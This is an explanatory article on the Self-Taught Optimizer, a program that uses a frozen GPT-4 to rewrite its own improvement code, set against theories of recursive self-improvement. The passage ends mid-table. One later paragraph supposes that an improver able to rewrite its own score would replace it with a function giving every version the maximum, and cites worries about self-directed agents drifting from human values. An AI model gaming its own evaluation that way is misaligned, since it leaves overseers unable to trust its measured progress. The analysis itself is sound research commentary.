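# The Self-Taught Optimizer: a program that improves its own code with an unchanging language model

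## Scaffolds, frozen models and the test of improving the improver

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is a method in which a short program uses a language model to improve other programs, then applies the same process to its own source code. Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai published it in October 2023 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They claim that GPT-4, the language model in their experiments, can write code that calls GPT-4 to improve that same code, and that the resulting program does significantly better than the original on a small set of tasks. They don't call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

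In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. Deciding whether a system does this requires examining what produces the improvements as well as the results. In STOP, a fixed language model and code that changes produce the improvements together.

### The model and the code around it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training on a vast body of writing until the model predicts the next piece of text well. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same throughout the process being described. The same request to a frozen model can still produce different answers, because its output is chosen partly at random from likely continuations, and rewording the request can produce a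 much better answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore treat the model in their mathematics as a black box, a randomized function from text to text that other code can run but cannot inspect.

A scaffold is ordinary program code that makes structured calls to a language model and uses the answers. Suppose someone wants a spam filter and has a thousand messages already labeled as spam or not. A simple scaffold sends the model the same request five times, runs each of the five programs on the messages, and returns the one that labels the most messages correctly. If a single request yields a good program 20% of the time, five independent requests yield at least one good program about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the test on labeled messages identifies it. The model is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from repeating the request and testing the answers.

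The count of correct labels is a utility, a function that gives better candidate solutions higher scores. This kind of scaffold depends heavily on its utility. If the thousand messages are unlike the mail that arrives next month, the scaffold may well return a program that works on those messages but fails on everything else.

Researchers have designed much more elaborate scaffolds than this one by hand. Tree of Thoughts, for example, leads the model through branching paths of reasoning steps instead of a single line. Zelikman and colleagues observe that designing a scaffold is itself an optimization problem. A scaffold is text, like the spam filter, and can be scored by the quality of the solutions it returns. An "improver" is a scaffold that takes in a solution and a utility and returns a solution meant to score higher. So, in principle, the solution it takes in can itself be an improver.

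### Where the idea comes from

The idea that such a loop might reinforce itself is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. (Virginia Tech's record gives the paper a copyright date of 1965, and later authors cite either year.) Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on the machine's skill at designing machines, so one that beat everyone at chess and chemistry but was mediocre at machine design would not start an explosion.

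Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a September 1966 passage by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognize an improvement. The programs of his day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. In the spam example, the program uses the utility to recognize improvements, and a person had to supply that utility.

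*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) made the idea rigorous. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it should maximize. The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites of the code and possible proofs until it proves that switching to the new code now gives higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing the search. The machine then switches. The new code can replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher.

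In that theorem, the alternative to switching is to go on searching, so the proof has to account for every better rewrite that the old code might have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, any change the machine makes on this basis is globally optimal relative to what they can prove. The proof also has to account for how a rewrite affects later ones. One of his examples is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this change saves more time than it takes to make, without working out the exact utility of either option. A rewrite that helped a little with today's tasks but crippled all later searching would fail the test if the harm outweighed the help over the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber describes improvement, improvement of the improver, and all higher levels as collapsed into one.

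The drawback is that a Gödel machine must ignore any change it cannot prove is an improvement. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful changes have no proof within the axioms, and others have proofs that no realistic computer would find in time. STOP relies on measured scores instead, and Zelikman and colleagues do not try to prove that any revision is optimal. Scores are far easier to obtain than proofs, but they cover only what somebody chose to measure, so a change that raises the score at one level of self-improvement may not be an improvement at the others, a mismatch that Schmidhuber's proof rules out.

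Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the term "seed AI" for an AI capable of improving its own intelligence, emphasized the gap between those levels. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit his writings of 2001 and 2007 with defining recursive self-improvement as improvement that expands the capacity to improve, rather than just task performance. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky grants that the mouse made people more productive, but argues that the process never took off because the mouse did not make them much more productive at creating further gains in productivity. The size of that second effect can be hard to determine. In an exchange quoted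 under Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that modern computer tools make an office worker only 10% more productive, and asked whether anyone would believe that figure for the task of creating better computer tools. Only the second question bears on recursion, and a productivity figure for ordinary office work does not answer it.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement in software. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better at anything. A computer virus, for example, may rewrite itself to evade detection software while its underlying algorithm stays the same. Self-improvement makes a program better suited to its task, as when a genetic algorithm generates variants of a solution and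 keeps those that score best. The early gains tend to be large and the later ones small, and the overall algorithm is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable. Recursive self-improvement requires that the system "gets better at getting better", with each new version better than the original at optimizing future versions.

Yampolskiy says that a system that acquires more memory of the type it already has does not meet that last definition, because it runs better but is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. In 2015, he knew of no working recursively self-improving software. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached this level.

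### Better at what?

These authors share a requirement, that the process which produces improvements must itself improve. It is convenient to call this the meta-level criterion. The wording leaves something open, though, because a process can get better at one thing and not at another. On a weak reading, a revised improver meets the criterion if it is better at improving solutions to ordinary tasks such as the spam filter. On a strong reading it must also be better at producing further improvers. (Yampolskiy uses "weak" and "strong" differently: "weak self-improvement" is his other name for self-improvement, and "strong self-improvement" for the recursive kind.)

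A lathe, a machine that spins a piece of wood or metal against a cutting edge, can make chair legs and also parts for another lathe. If a toolmaker uses one to build a new lathe that spins wood faster, the chair legs come out smoother and the chairs are better. But a lathe needs accurate steel parts, and the new lathe cuts steel no more accurately than the old one did. The next lathe will be no better than one the old lathe could have made, so the toolmaker has met only the weak reading.

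Suppose the new lathe holds its cutting tool more steadily. It makes better chair legs, and also better spindles and screws for building lathes. The next lathe is therefore more accurate than one the old lathe would have made from the same plans, which satisfies the strong reading.

To find out whether a new lathe is better than the old one at making lathes, one would have to use each to build a lathe from the same plans and the same steel, then compare the results. A series of improved lathes would not be enough evidence, because a toolmaker could have built them all on the original machine, each time copying the latest model and correcting a fault in its design.

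The weak reading is reasonable for someone who only wants better solutions. An improver's job is to improve solutions, and if it does that job better, the process that produces improvements has improved in an ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues count self-improvement as recursive if the improvement mechanism itself has improved, which could fit either reading. But the weak reading is not enough for the arguments that made people interested in recursion. Good's explosion happens because machines design better designers, and Yampolskiy's definition concerns the optimization of future versions. On Yudkowsky's account, the computer mouse raised productivity, but that was still not enough for the recursive process.

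How much the choice of reading matters in practice depends on how much the two abilities overlap. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy reports, reasoned by induction that if one AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. He assumed that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation (the "proportionality thesis"). He also said the argument could fail if the properties people want to amplify don't correlate with the ability to design better software, a possibility he called the correlation obstacle.

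The qualities that make a lathe good for making chairs only partly overlap with those that make it good for making lathes, since steadiness helps with both but speed helps only with chairs. One might expect more overlap with programs, because an improver is itself a program and revising it is a programming task. This is a reason to hope that skill at ordinary tasks correlates with skill at self-improvement, but the correlation would have to be tested. Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that does better on downstream tasks, the ordinary problems used to test improvers, need not be better at optimizing itself.

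### Why persistence is a separate question

Neither reading settles how long improvement continues, though writers on the subject often conflate the two matters. Yampolskiy adds to his definition that a true recursively self-improving system should escape diminishing returns and make more substantial improvements over time. The LessWrong wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* goes further, claiming that once an agent can improve its ability to make self-improvements, each step will yield exponentially more than the one before.

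Gains can shrink towards a limit even when each improver is better than the last at making improvers. Suppose the first lathe works to within 0.10 mm, and the steel available for bearings makes anything finer than 0.02 mm impossible. Each lathe builds a successor with half as much error above that limit, so the errors run 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.025 mm. Every lathe is better than its predecessor at making lathes, so the strong reading holds at every step. Yet each gain is half the previous one, and the workshop never gets below 0.02 mm.

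Yampolskiy himself describes a case in software where the gains run out. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and some compilers also optimize the code for speed. When such a compiler is applied to its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient, the second another 3%, and a few more passes might add nothing. These percentages are illustrative guesses, and they compound to a little under 24%.

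Improvement can also continue when the criterion is not met on either reading. The toolmaker could keep making better chairs on the same lathe for forty years by correcting one fault in their design each year. Yudkowsky calls such a case, in which one component optimizes another, "non-recursive optimization".

Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) predicts that if someone takes a process capable of significant progress in developing other processes and turns it on itself, it will either flatline or take off, and that steady progress at a human scale is extremely unlikely. John von Neumann had earlier suggested that machines that build machines produce simpler ones than themselves below some threshold of complexity, and that the process can become explosive above it.

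Yampolskiy raises a more mundane danger, that bugs may slowly build up. An error that doesn't harm performance is hard to detect, so it can pass from version to version and combine with others until the system malfunctions or rates its successors wrongly. This could happen even if every revision looked like an improvement at the time. Comparing two improvers over one round can provide evidence about the weak or the strong reading, but this kind of fault would show only over more rounds.

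## What the formal analysis defines and how the system is classified

STOP scores an improver by its meta-utility, û, which is the average utility of the solutions it returns on a set of downstream tasks. The researchers wrote the first improver, called the seed, which asks the language model for several new versions of a solution and returns the one that scores highest. In each round of self-application, the current improver receives û and its own source code and tries to return code with a higher û. û measures skill at ordinary tasks, which is all the weak reading requires. The strong reading requires a score for how well an improver improves improvers, which is much harder to define.

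Suppose improver A rewrites an improver and produces B. Judging A's work requires a score for B. If that score depends partly on how well B improves improvers, B must rewrite an improver to produce C, and C then needs a score of the same kind. The definition keeps referring to itself and never produces a number. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a non-circular definition of this skill isn't obvious, but they give one in an appendix.

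### A coin toss that ends the regress

The formal analysis first replaces improvers with maximizers, a slightly simpler kind of program. A maximizer takes a utility and returns a solution, without starting from an existing one. It can serve as an improver by ignoring the starting solution, and an improver can serve as a maximizer if the starting solution is packaged with the utility. Since maximizers are text, a maximizer can return another maximizer as its solution.

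The score of a maximizer M, written u^λ, is defined by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, M works on the downstream tasks, and its score is the average utility of its solutions. On tails, M writes a new maximizer, which takes M's place, and the coin is tossed again. When M writes a new maximizer, its objective is u^λ itself. The definition is therefore recursive, like a program that calls itself, and the recursion ends at the first heads.

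With λ = 0.5, the possibilities are as follows.

| Tosses | Probability | Program that works on the downstream tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | M |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | the maximizer that M writes |
| Tails, tails, heads | 0.125 | the maximizer that M's successor writes |
| Tails, tails, tails, heads | 0.0625 | the next one in the line |

The expected score is the average of these programs' downstream scores, weighted by the probabilities λ, λ(1−λ), λ(1−λ)² and so on. A chain uses 1/λ maximizers on average, which is two at λ = 0.5 and ten at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, M's own downstream score carries 10% of the weight and its descendants' scores carry the rest.

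Counting descendants' scores can change which maximizer ranks higher. In an invented example, maximizer P scores 0.80 on downstream tasks, but all its descendants score 0.60. Maximizer Q scores 0.70, and all its descendants score 0.80. P ranks higher on downstream tasks alone. With λ = 0.5, Q ranks higher, because P gets 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70 and Q gets 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.75.

So u^λ rewards the skill that the strong reading is about, although it mixes that skill with M's own ability at ordinary tasks. It also counts every descendant by its downstream score, so a maximizer would get no credit for writing ingenious maximizers if none of them ever solved an ordinary task. That seems reasonable, since maximizers that only produce more maximizers have no practical use.

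Computing the score could take a very long time. The figure of 1/λ counts only the maximizers along one chain, but a maximizer that uses u^λ to test its candidates starts a new chain for each of them. If it tests five candidates, then at λ = 0.5 each evaluation leads to three more on average, because half the time it leads to none and half the time to six, five for the candidates and one for the winner. Without a limit, the work would tend to grow indefinitely. The paper's formal setting imposes a maximum running time on every program, and the first maximizer can request only as many candidates as fit within it.

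Zelikman and colleagues also warn that reaching a fixed point does not show that a program is the best possible maximizer. A program is at a fixed point if it returns itself when asked for the best possible maximizer under u^λ, so that further rounds would change nothing. Such a program may equally well be a minimizer, because only the seed, the program that starts the process, favors maximizing over minimizing. For example, a program that gets ten candidates from the model and keeps the worst would, when asked for a maximizer, return the worst one it can find, which might well be a copy of itself.

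The loop used in the experiments has the same weakness. The seed improver keeps the candidate with the best score, but that rule is part of the code it rewrites, so a later improver may use a different one. The outer loop, which starts each round, accepts whatever the current improver returns without checking that the new version is better. A Gödel machine, by contrast, keeps its old code until it has proved that switching to the new code is better.

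### What the experiments optimized

The experiments optimized û, the average downstream score, and u^λ appears only in the appendix. Zelikman and colleagues describe û as a heuristic approximation for choosing good improvers and give two intuitions for it. An improver that is good at improving downstream solutions may be more likely to be a good scaffold in general, and therefore good at self-improvement. Choosing the improvers that do best over a single round may also lead to better results over several rounds. One limitation they list is that û measures an improver's quality only indirectly.

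Both intuitions are plausible and resemble Chalmers's assumption that skill at designing intelligent systems grows in proportion to intelligence. The formal analysis doesn't establish either one, because it defines a score that takes descendants into account without showing that this score is high whenever û is high.

The current improver does the rewriting in each round, so its skill at rewriting improvers matters during a run. But û does not measure that skill when the improver chooses among candidates. Suppose the candidates are improvers with the same scores as P and Q. The current improver keeps P, which scores 0.80 against Q's 0.70. In the next round, P writes a successor that scores 0.60, whereas Q would have written one that scores 0.80. The authors recognize that any attempt at improvement may make performance worse, which can lead to further deterioration.

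The paper mentions that û could be extended to cover several rounds of work on the same downstream solution. This would reward an improver that keeps finding ways to make a spam filter better, for example, but it still wouldn't measure how well the improver rewrites improvers.

### A guarantee that needs far more tasks

Another part of the appendix asks whether a high û would carry over to new tasks. Here the authors imagine a whole distribution of downstream tasks, from which someone has drawn n tasks independently to compute û. They write ū for the improver's expected score over the entire distribution. Their Lemma 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, û and ū differ by less than ε for every improver of at most l characters, where

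ε = √[(l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

and |Σ| is the number of different characters in the alphabet.

The proof starts with a single improver, chosen in advance. Its û is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, so it is unlikely to be far from its expected value. But a search could end up with any program, and a few of the many possible programs may do well on the chosen tasks by luck. The proof therefore adds up the risk of a misleading average over every program of the permitted length. The term l ln|Σ| reflects the number of these programs. When ε is small, the improver with the highest û is nearly the best available, with a ū within 2ε of the highest.

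The main experiment used five tasks. If programs have at most 2,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 100, and δ is 0.05, then l ln|Σ| is about 9,210 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so ε is the square root of 9,213/5, or about 43. Utilities in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so û and ū can never differ by more than 1, and the lemma's bound adds no information at this scale.

Getting ε below 1 would take more than 9,200 tasks, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 920,000. With only five tasks, shorter programs wouldn't help much, because the ln(1/δ) term alone gives an ε of 0.77.

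The five tasks were also identical copies of one puzzle, the parity puzzle. Its hidden rule labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, and a program has to infer the rule from example strings, some with wrong labels. Copies were used because the language model's answers vary between attempts. Averaging over the copies gives a more reliable result for that puzzle, but they aren't a sample of different tasks. The lemma could apply only to a distribution containing only this puzzle, and it would then concern repeated attempts at the same task.

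This doesn't mean that the improvers overfitted, because the lemma has to cover every possible program, including those that memorize the answers. In the experiments, the prompts asking GPT-4 to rewrite an improver left out the downstream task and described û only as an average over tasks. Zelikman and colleagues argue that withholding the tasks makes overfitting harder, which seems right, but only experiments can show how well a particular improver carries over to new tasks. Even a much tighter bound would help only with the weak reading, since ū measures downstream performance just as û does.

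### Where the classifications put STOP

Zelikman and colleagues call their subject "recursively self-improving code generation" rather than full recursive self-improvement, because STOP refines only the scaffold that calls the model. Earlier theories allowed a system to refine every aspect of its code.

This qualification is about which parts change, while the meta-level criterion is about what the changes accomplish. A system might rewrite everything, including its model's weights, without getting better at improving itself, or it might rewrite one short file and get much better at it. So calling STOP "not full" doesn't settle whether it meets the criterion on either reading. In their conclusion, the authors say their results indicate that a language model can optimize itself without altering its weights or architecture. They also note that developers might add fine-tuning, which is further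 training that does change the weights, to the loop.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, agree that a system need not rewrite its weights to count as what they call recursive self-design. They require a target system that one can inspect and modify, an AI-driven process that proposes changes to it, selection based on feedback, and retained versions that can serve as starting points for later rounds. They rate STOP "full" on selection but only "partial" on the target system because the model's weights are fixed, which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. They rate the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, "full" on the target system, although it too uses frozen models. None of their four conditions requires a new version to be better at producing further versions, so a system could satisfy all of them and still fail the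 strong reading.

In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask the more pertinent question of whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. They describe a progression from fixed loops that improve a product, to agents that modify themselves, to systems that improve the improvement process. They place STOP among the self-modifying agents, along with the Darwin Gödel Machine, and caution that such systems may still generate and evaluate changes by a fixed procedure.

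Only part of that caution applies to STOP. The evaluation is fixed, because û stays the same throughout. But the improver contains the procedure for generating changes: the wording of the prompt, the number of candidates, and the rule for choosing among them. Self-application can rewrite all of these, within fixed budgets, so STOP has a good claim to the last category by the survey's own question. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It groups STOP with agents that rewrite their own code and credits later work with rewrites that reach "the routine that proposes them", although STOP's improver is that routine.

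A better reason to keep STOP out of the last category is that it can rewrite its procedure for making improvements but doesn't select rewrites for their effect on later ones. Niu and colleagues observe that the best current agent may not be the one that produces the strongest descendants. They describe the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the quality of its descendants. This resembles u^λ, but STOP's experiments didn't evaluate improvers this way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) also note in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one.

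Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, classify systems by whether the evaluator stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and they consider it convergent. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also modifies the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. STOP doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it modifies the machinery but keeps the evaluator. "Bounded" is the better label because that evaluator, û, is a fixed external anchor.

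That label doesn't decide between the two readings. A toolmaker who tests every lathe with the same gauge has a fixed evaluator, but each lathe may still be better than the last at making lathes. Being bounded has more to do with how long improvement can continue. *Dalek* (2026) calls STOP a minimal form of the self-improvement loop, which is accurate but leaves open whether the loop improves its own ability to improve.

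### Whether fixed parts disqualify a system

Some critics would deny that a system with a fixed improvement loop can improve itself for long. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that a loop people design in advance may work in one domain but fail in another, so people have to step in again. They also argue that a loop that suits a weak system may become ineffective as the system grows more capable.

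One of their examples is STaR, an earlier method also led by Zelikman, in which a model trains on its own chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. STaR changes the model's weights but follows a fixed procedure, while STOP freezes the model and allows much of the procedure to change. Objecting to fixed procedures is therefore different from objecting to frozen models.

Liu and van der Schaar recognize that people set up every such system at the start. They focus on who makes the decisions that shape learning as it happens. In STOP, the improver's code determines what to ask the model, how to divide the available calls and which answers to keep. The researchers choose the tasks, the score and the number of rounds. The loop also doesn't give the improver a record of earlier rounds that it could use to work out which kinds of change had helped. The objection therefore has some force,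 particularly against the fixed score. If every candidate did almost perfectly on the chosen task, û could no longer distinguish a good improver from an excellent one.

Another problem is that GPT-4, which writes the proposed code in every round, is frozen and never gets better at it. A better scaffold can only give it better prompts and discard more of its bad answers. In Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, by contrast, the designer itself improves with each generation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a change to one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

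The Self-Taught Optimizer uses a fixed language model, but every self-improving system depends on something it doesn't change. A Gödel machine has a hardwired rule that determines how its state changes from one step to the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it also cannot rewrite the part of its state that holds the time and the inputs from its environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine has frozen models and a fixed outer loop. If any fixed part disqualified a system, no system would qualify, including the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber designed as the ideal case.

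A critic could fairly object that some fixed parts matter more than others. A Gödel machine's hardware is fixed, but the machine can revise the software that searches for better code. GPT-4 supplies much of the skill in STOP, so freezing it is a far greater restriction than fixing a clock. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws the system's boundary differently for the Darwin Gödel Machine, counting the agent's code as part of its changeable state but excluding calls to frozen models. STOP can reasonably be described the same way, with GPT-4 as an outside resource and improvement judged by whether the code gets better at using it, though this doesn't make GPT-4 any less important.

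A frozen model leaves less room for improvement, as the critic says, but it leaves some. Zelikman and colleagues give an example in their formal analysis. A language model can produce only a limited amount of text in one response, and the seed improver returns a single response, so it can't produce a program longer than that limit. A different improver can make several calls to the same model and combine the answers into a longer program, so it could write improvers that the seed never could. Like the steel in the earlier lathe example, a frozen model can limit how far a system improves without preventing it from meeting the strong reading along the way.

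Giving the system control over everything would create other problems. If an improver could rewrite û, the easiest way to raise its score would be to replace û with a function that gives every improver the maximum score. Liu and van der Schaar prefer to divide control between people and agents, warning that an agent in sole charge of its own learning might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

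The researchers could have kept the same frozen model and outer loop but used u^λ in place of û. That score would also have been fixed, but it would have given an improver credit for the improvers it went on to write. STOP's choice of score therefore counts against the strong reading more directly than its frozen model or fixed loop does.

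## Runs with weaker models and what the dependence on GPT-4 implies

With GPT-4, the average score on the parity puzzle rose over the first three rounds of self-application. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the procedure with two weaker models: GPT-3.5-turbo (GPT-4's predecessor) and Mixtral-8x7B (whose weights anyone can download). They ran STOP 25 times with each, compared with five times with GPT-4. The average fell with both weaker models.

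With these models, STOP failed on average but not in every run. In 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%), the score rose by at least 3%, so GPT-3.5 can sometimes write a better improver than the seed. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 4% and 30% (a 95% interval). Scores also vary from one evaluation of an improver to the next, so luck may explain some of the three gains. The average can also fall without most runs getting worse, because a few large drops can pull it down.

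GPT-3.5 also had the higher starting score. Before any self-application, the seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's tendency to propose complex solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-3.5 was therefore better than GPT-4 at improving parity programs but worse at improving improvers, which is consistent with the correlation obstacle.

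GPT-4's lower starting score may have made its progress easier. If it lost points because its programs ran too long, a scaffold could recover those points by steering it towards faster programs, without GPT-4 having to find a cleverer way to solve the puzzle. That would still be a real gain from scaffolding, but a model that rarely ran out of time would have had less to gain this way.

### How the weaker models went wrong

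GPT-3.5 generally proposed reasonable ideas, such as genetic algorithms and local search, but its code for them was often too simple or wrong. Zelikman and colleagues describe two resulting failures that they didn't see with GPT-4.

Some improvers did little harm to short programs but a lot to long ones. One example randomly replaces strings in a program, with a low probability for each line. Suppose the probability is 2% per line and any replacement breaks the program. A 5-line program then survives 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and a 30-line program 55% (0.98³⁰). The starting solution to the puzzle is short and the improver is longer, so these replacements are more likely to break the improver.

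The meta-utility û comes from running the improver on the short program, so in this example it reflects only the 10% risk. The rest of the damage appears one round later, when the improver is given its own source code. An improver like this can therefore be selected and then produce a broken successor. GPT-3.5 wrote real programs with this flaw, which the formal analysis had illustrated with the hypothetical Maximizer P.

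Other runs stopped improving. When most of GPT-3.5's candidates made solutions worse, the best of them could be a program that returned its input unchanged because of a bug. Such a program gets the same score as the starting solution, which beats an improver that returns broken code. But when the next round gives it its own source code to improve, it returns that unchanged too, so the run makes no further progress.

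Mixtral was poor at improving solutions to the puzzle, yet its average declined more gradually than GPT-3.5's, partly because its edits were small and mostly harmless. It reworded the prompt, improved the documentation, or added caching, which stores results so that the program needn't compute them again. The slower decline isn't evidence that Mixtral was better at self-improvement, since a model that changed nothing wouldn't have declined either.

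### How a modest difference in skill can separate growth from decay

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, may partly explain the gap between GPT-4 and the others. But the gap doesn't require a sudden change, because repetition can turn a moderate difference in skill into opposite outcomes.

Suppose an improver asks the model for five candidates and returns the best one, even if all five are worse than its own code. Suppose also that each candidate has the same independent chance of being at least as good as its parent. A round avoids regress if at least one candidate is, and a run avoids regress only if every round does. The chances in the left-hand column are assumed for illustration, not measured from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

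| Chance that a candidate matches its parent | One round without regress | Four rounds without regress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 97% | 88% |

A model that succeeds half the time usually completes four rounds without harm, while one that succeeds a tenth of the time almost never does. Raising the success rate from 30% to 50% is a modest gain in skill, but it makes completing all four rounds likely rather than an even chance.

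In a real run, the chances would change as the improver changed. A damaged parent would be easier to match, but it would probably also get worse candidates from the model. On the strong reading, a better parent should get better candidates, so it would be worth checking whether the three GPT-3.5 runs that gained kept improving while the others got worse, which can't be seen in an average over 25 runs.

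The threshold in this example depends on the improver as well as the model. The 10% model would do as well with 33 candidates as the 50% model does with five. If the improver kept its own code whenever no candidate scored higher, runs with a weak model would stall instead of getting worse, barring errors in the scores. That rule wouldn't have stopped the improver that damaged long programs, though, because û could rate it highly.

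### What did GPT-4 contribute?

A limit set by the model's ability would explain why gains level off, but not why the weaker models' averages fell. Perhaps GPT-4 already had the ability, and the scaffold only drew it out. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) takes roughly this view of systems that improve code while the model stays fixed, and names STOP as one of them, arguing that rewriting the scaffold helps only as far as the frozen model allows. This fits the basic facts, since GPT-4 wrote the improved improvers and also answered their requests. But if the scaffold had already drawn out everything the weaker models could do, further rewriting should have left their averages unchanged.

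A minimum level of coding skill explains the decline better. Below that level, a model's edits break more than they fix, and the damage carries over to the next round. GPT-3.5 fits this explanation because it had decent ideas but wrote faulty code. However, three models are too few to locate a threshold, and they differ in much more than coding skill.

Later work also casts doubt on coding as the decisive skill. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes coding agents (language models set up to act on a computer) that revise their own scaffolds. It reports that neither a model's size nor its specialization in coding was enough to predict how well it improved itself. Before editing, the model has to work out why the current scaffold failed and what general change would help, and a model specialized in coding can be bad at that. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), about agents that write their own tools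 during a task, similarly found that weaker models lacked the high-level reasoning to create useful ones. STOP gives the model no record of failures, so the model has to guess what is wrong from the code and the description of the utility. The faults reported for GPT-3.5 were mostly in carrying out its guesses, so coding skill remains a plausible obstacle for STOP.

The setup may also have suited GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues wanted the model to be as creative as possible, so they tried several prompts for the seed and kept the one that seemed to produce the most novel proposals from GPT-4. Encouraging creativity makes sense for a model that can carry out an ambitious plan, but GPT-3.5 might have done better if the prompt had asked for one small, careful change. However, Mixtral's record shows that small changes can be trivial. The researchers say that stronger scaffolds and a larger budget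 might in principle overcome some of the limits of weaker models, but they thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model available at the time.

The last two explanations overlap. A minimum level of skill may well exist, but the table suggests that it would depend on the number of candidates and on what the improver does when they are all bad.

### Exchanging the improvers

In these runs, each model both wrote its own improvers and answered their requests, so the results don't show which job the weaker models struggled with. Running GPT-4's improvers with GPT-3.5 answering their requests, and GPT-3.5's improvers with GPT-4 answering, would help separate the two.

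If GPT-3.5 struggled because it writes poor improvers, it should score higher with GPT-4's improvers than with the seed, and its own improvers should do poorly even when run with GPT-4. If it struggled because it couldn't use an elaborate scaffold, GPT-4's improvers would help it little, while some of its own might work well with GPT-4. Testing whether the seed was a bad fit would require a different experiment, in which GPT-3.5 starts from a more cautious seed and gets more candidates per round.

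Nobody appears to have published this exchange for STOP, and part of it has become very difficult. The GPT-4 runs used gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists as shut down on March 26, 2026. OpenAI may in some cases provide dedicated capacity for a retired model, but ordinary users can no longer call this one. The company also set October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, a later version of GPT-4, and for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Zelikman and colleagues had warned in their limitations that relying on a closed model could harm reproducibility.

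The STOP paper prints the code of an improver that GPT-4 wrote, and Mixtral's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware could run that improver with Mixtral and compare it with the seed improver.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the whole STOP experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026, so evidence about newer models has to come from related systems. *Dalek*, from September 2026, still cites the original contrast between GPT-4 and weaker models.

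### What newer models do with scaffolds they rewrite

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) reported a result consistent with STOP's on a simpler problem, searching for better prompts. It found that small models of the time, the LLaMa-2 family and Mistral 7B, were of limited use for this. Those models are now long out of date, so the finding is weak evidence about small models in 2026.

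The closest recent parallel to STOP is Xu's (2026) *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*. A harness is the code around an agent that manages its prompts, tools and conversation history. Four frozen models started with the same 49-line harness. Each model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records of its attempts, and edited the harness it was running on. After five such rounds, Xu tested the result on tasks not used in those rounds, and also tested each model with a harness built by professional engineers (Claude Code for the GLM models, Codex for the GPT models). The scores below are average success rates in percent.

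| Model | Seed harness | Harness it rewrote | Change from seed (95% interval) | Engineers' harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | 59.01 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | 60.64 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.56 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | 55.12 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.33 |
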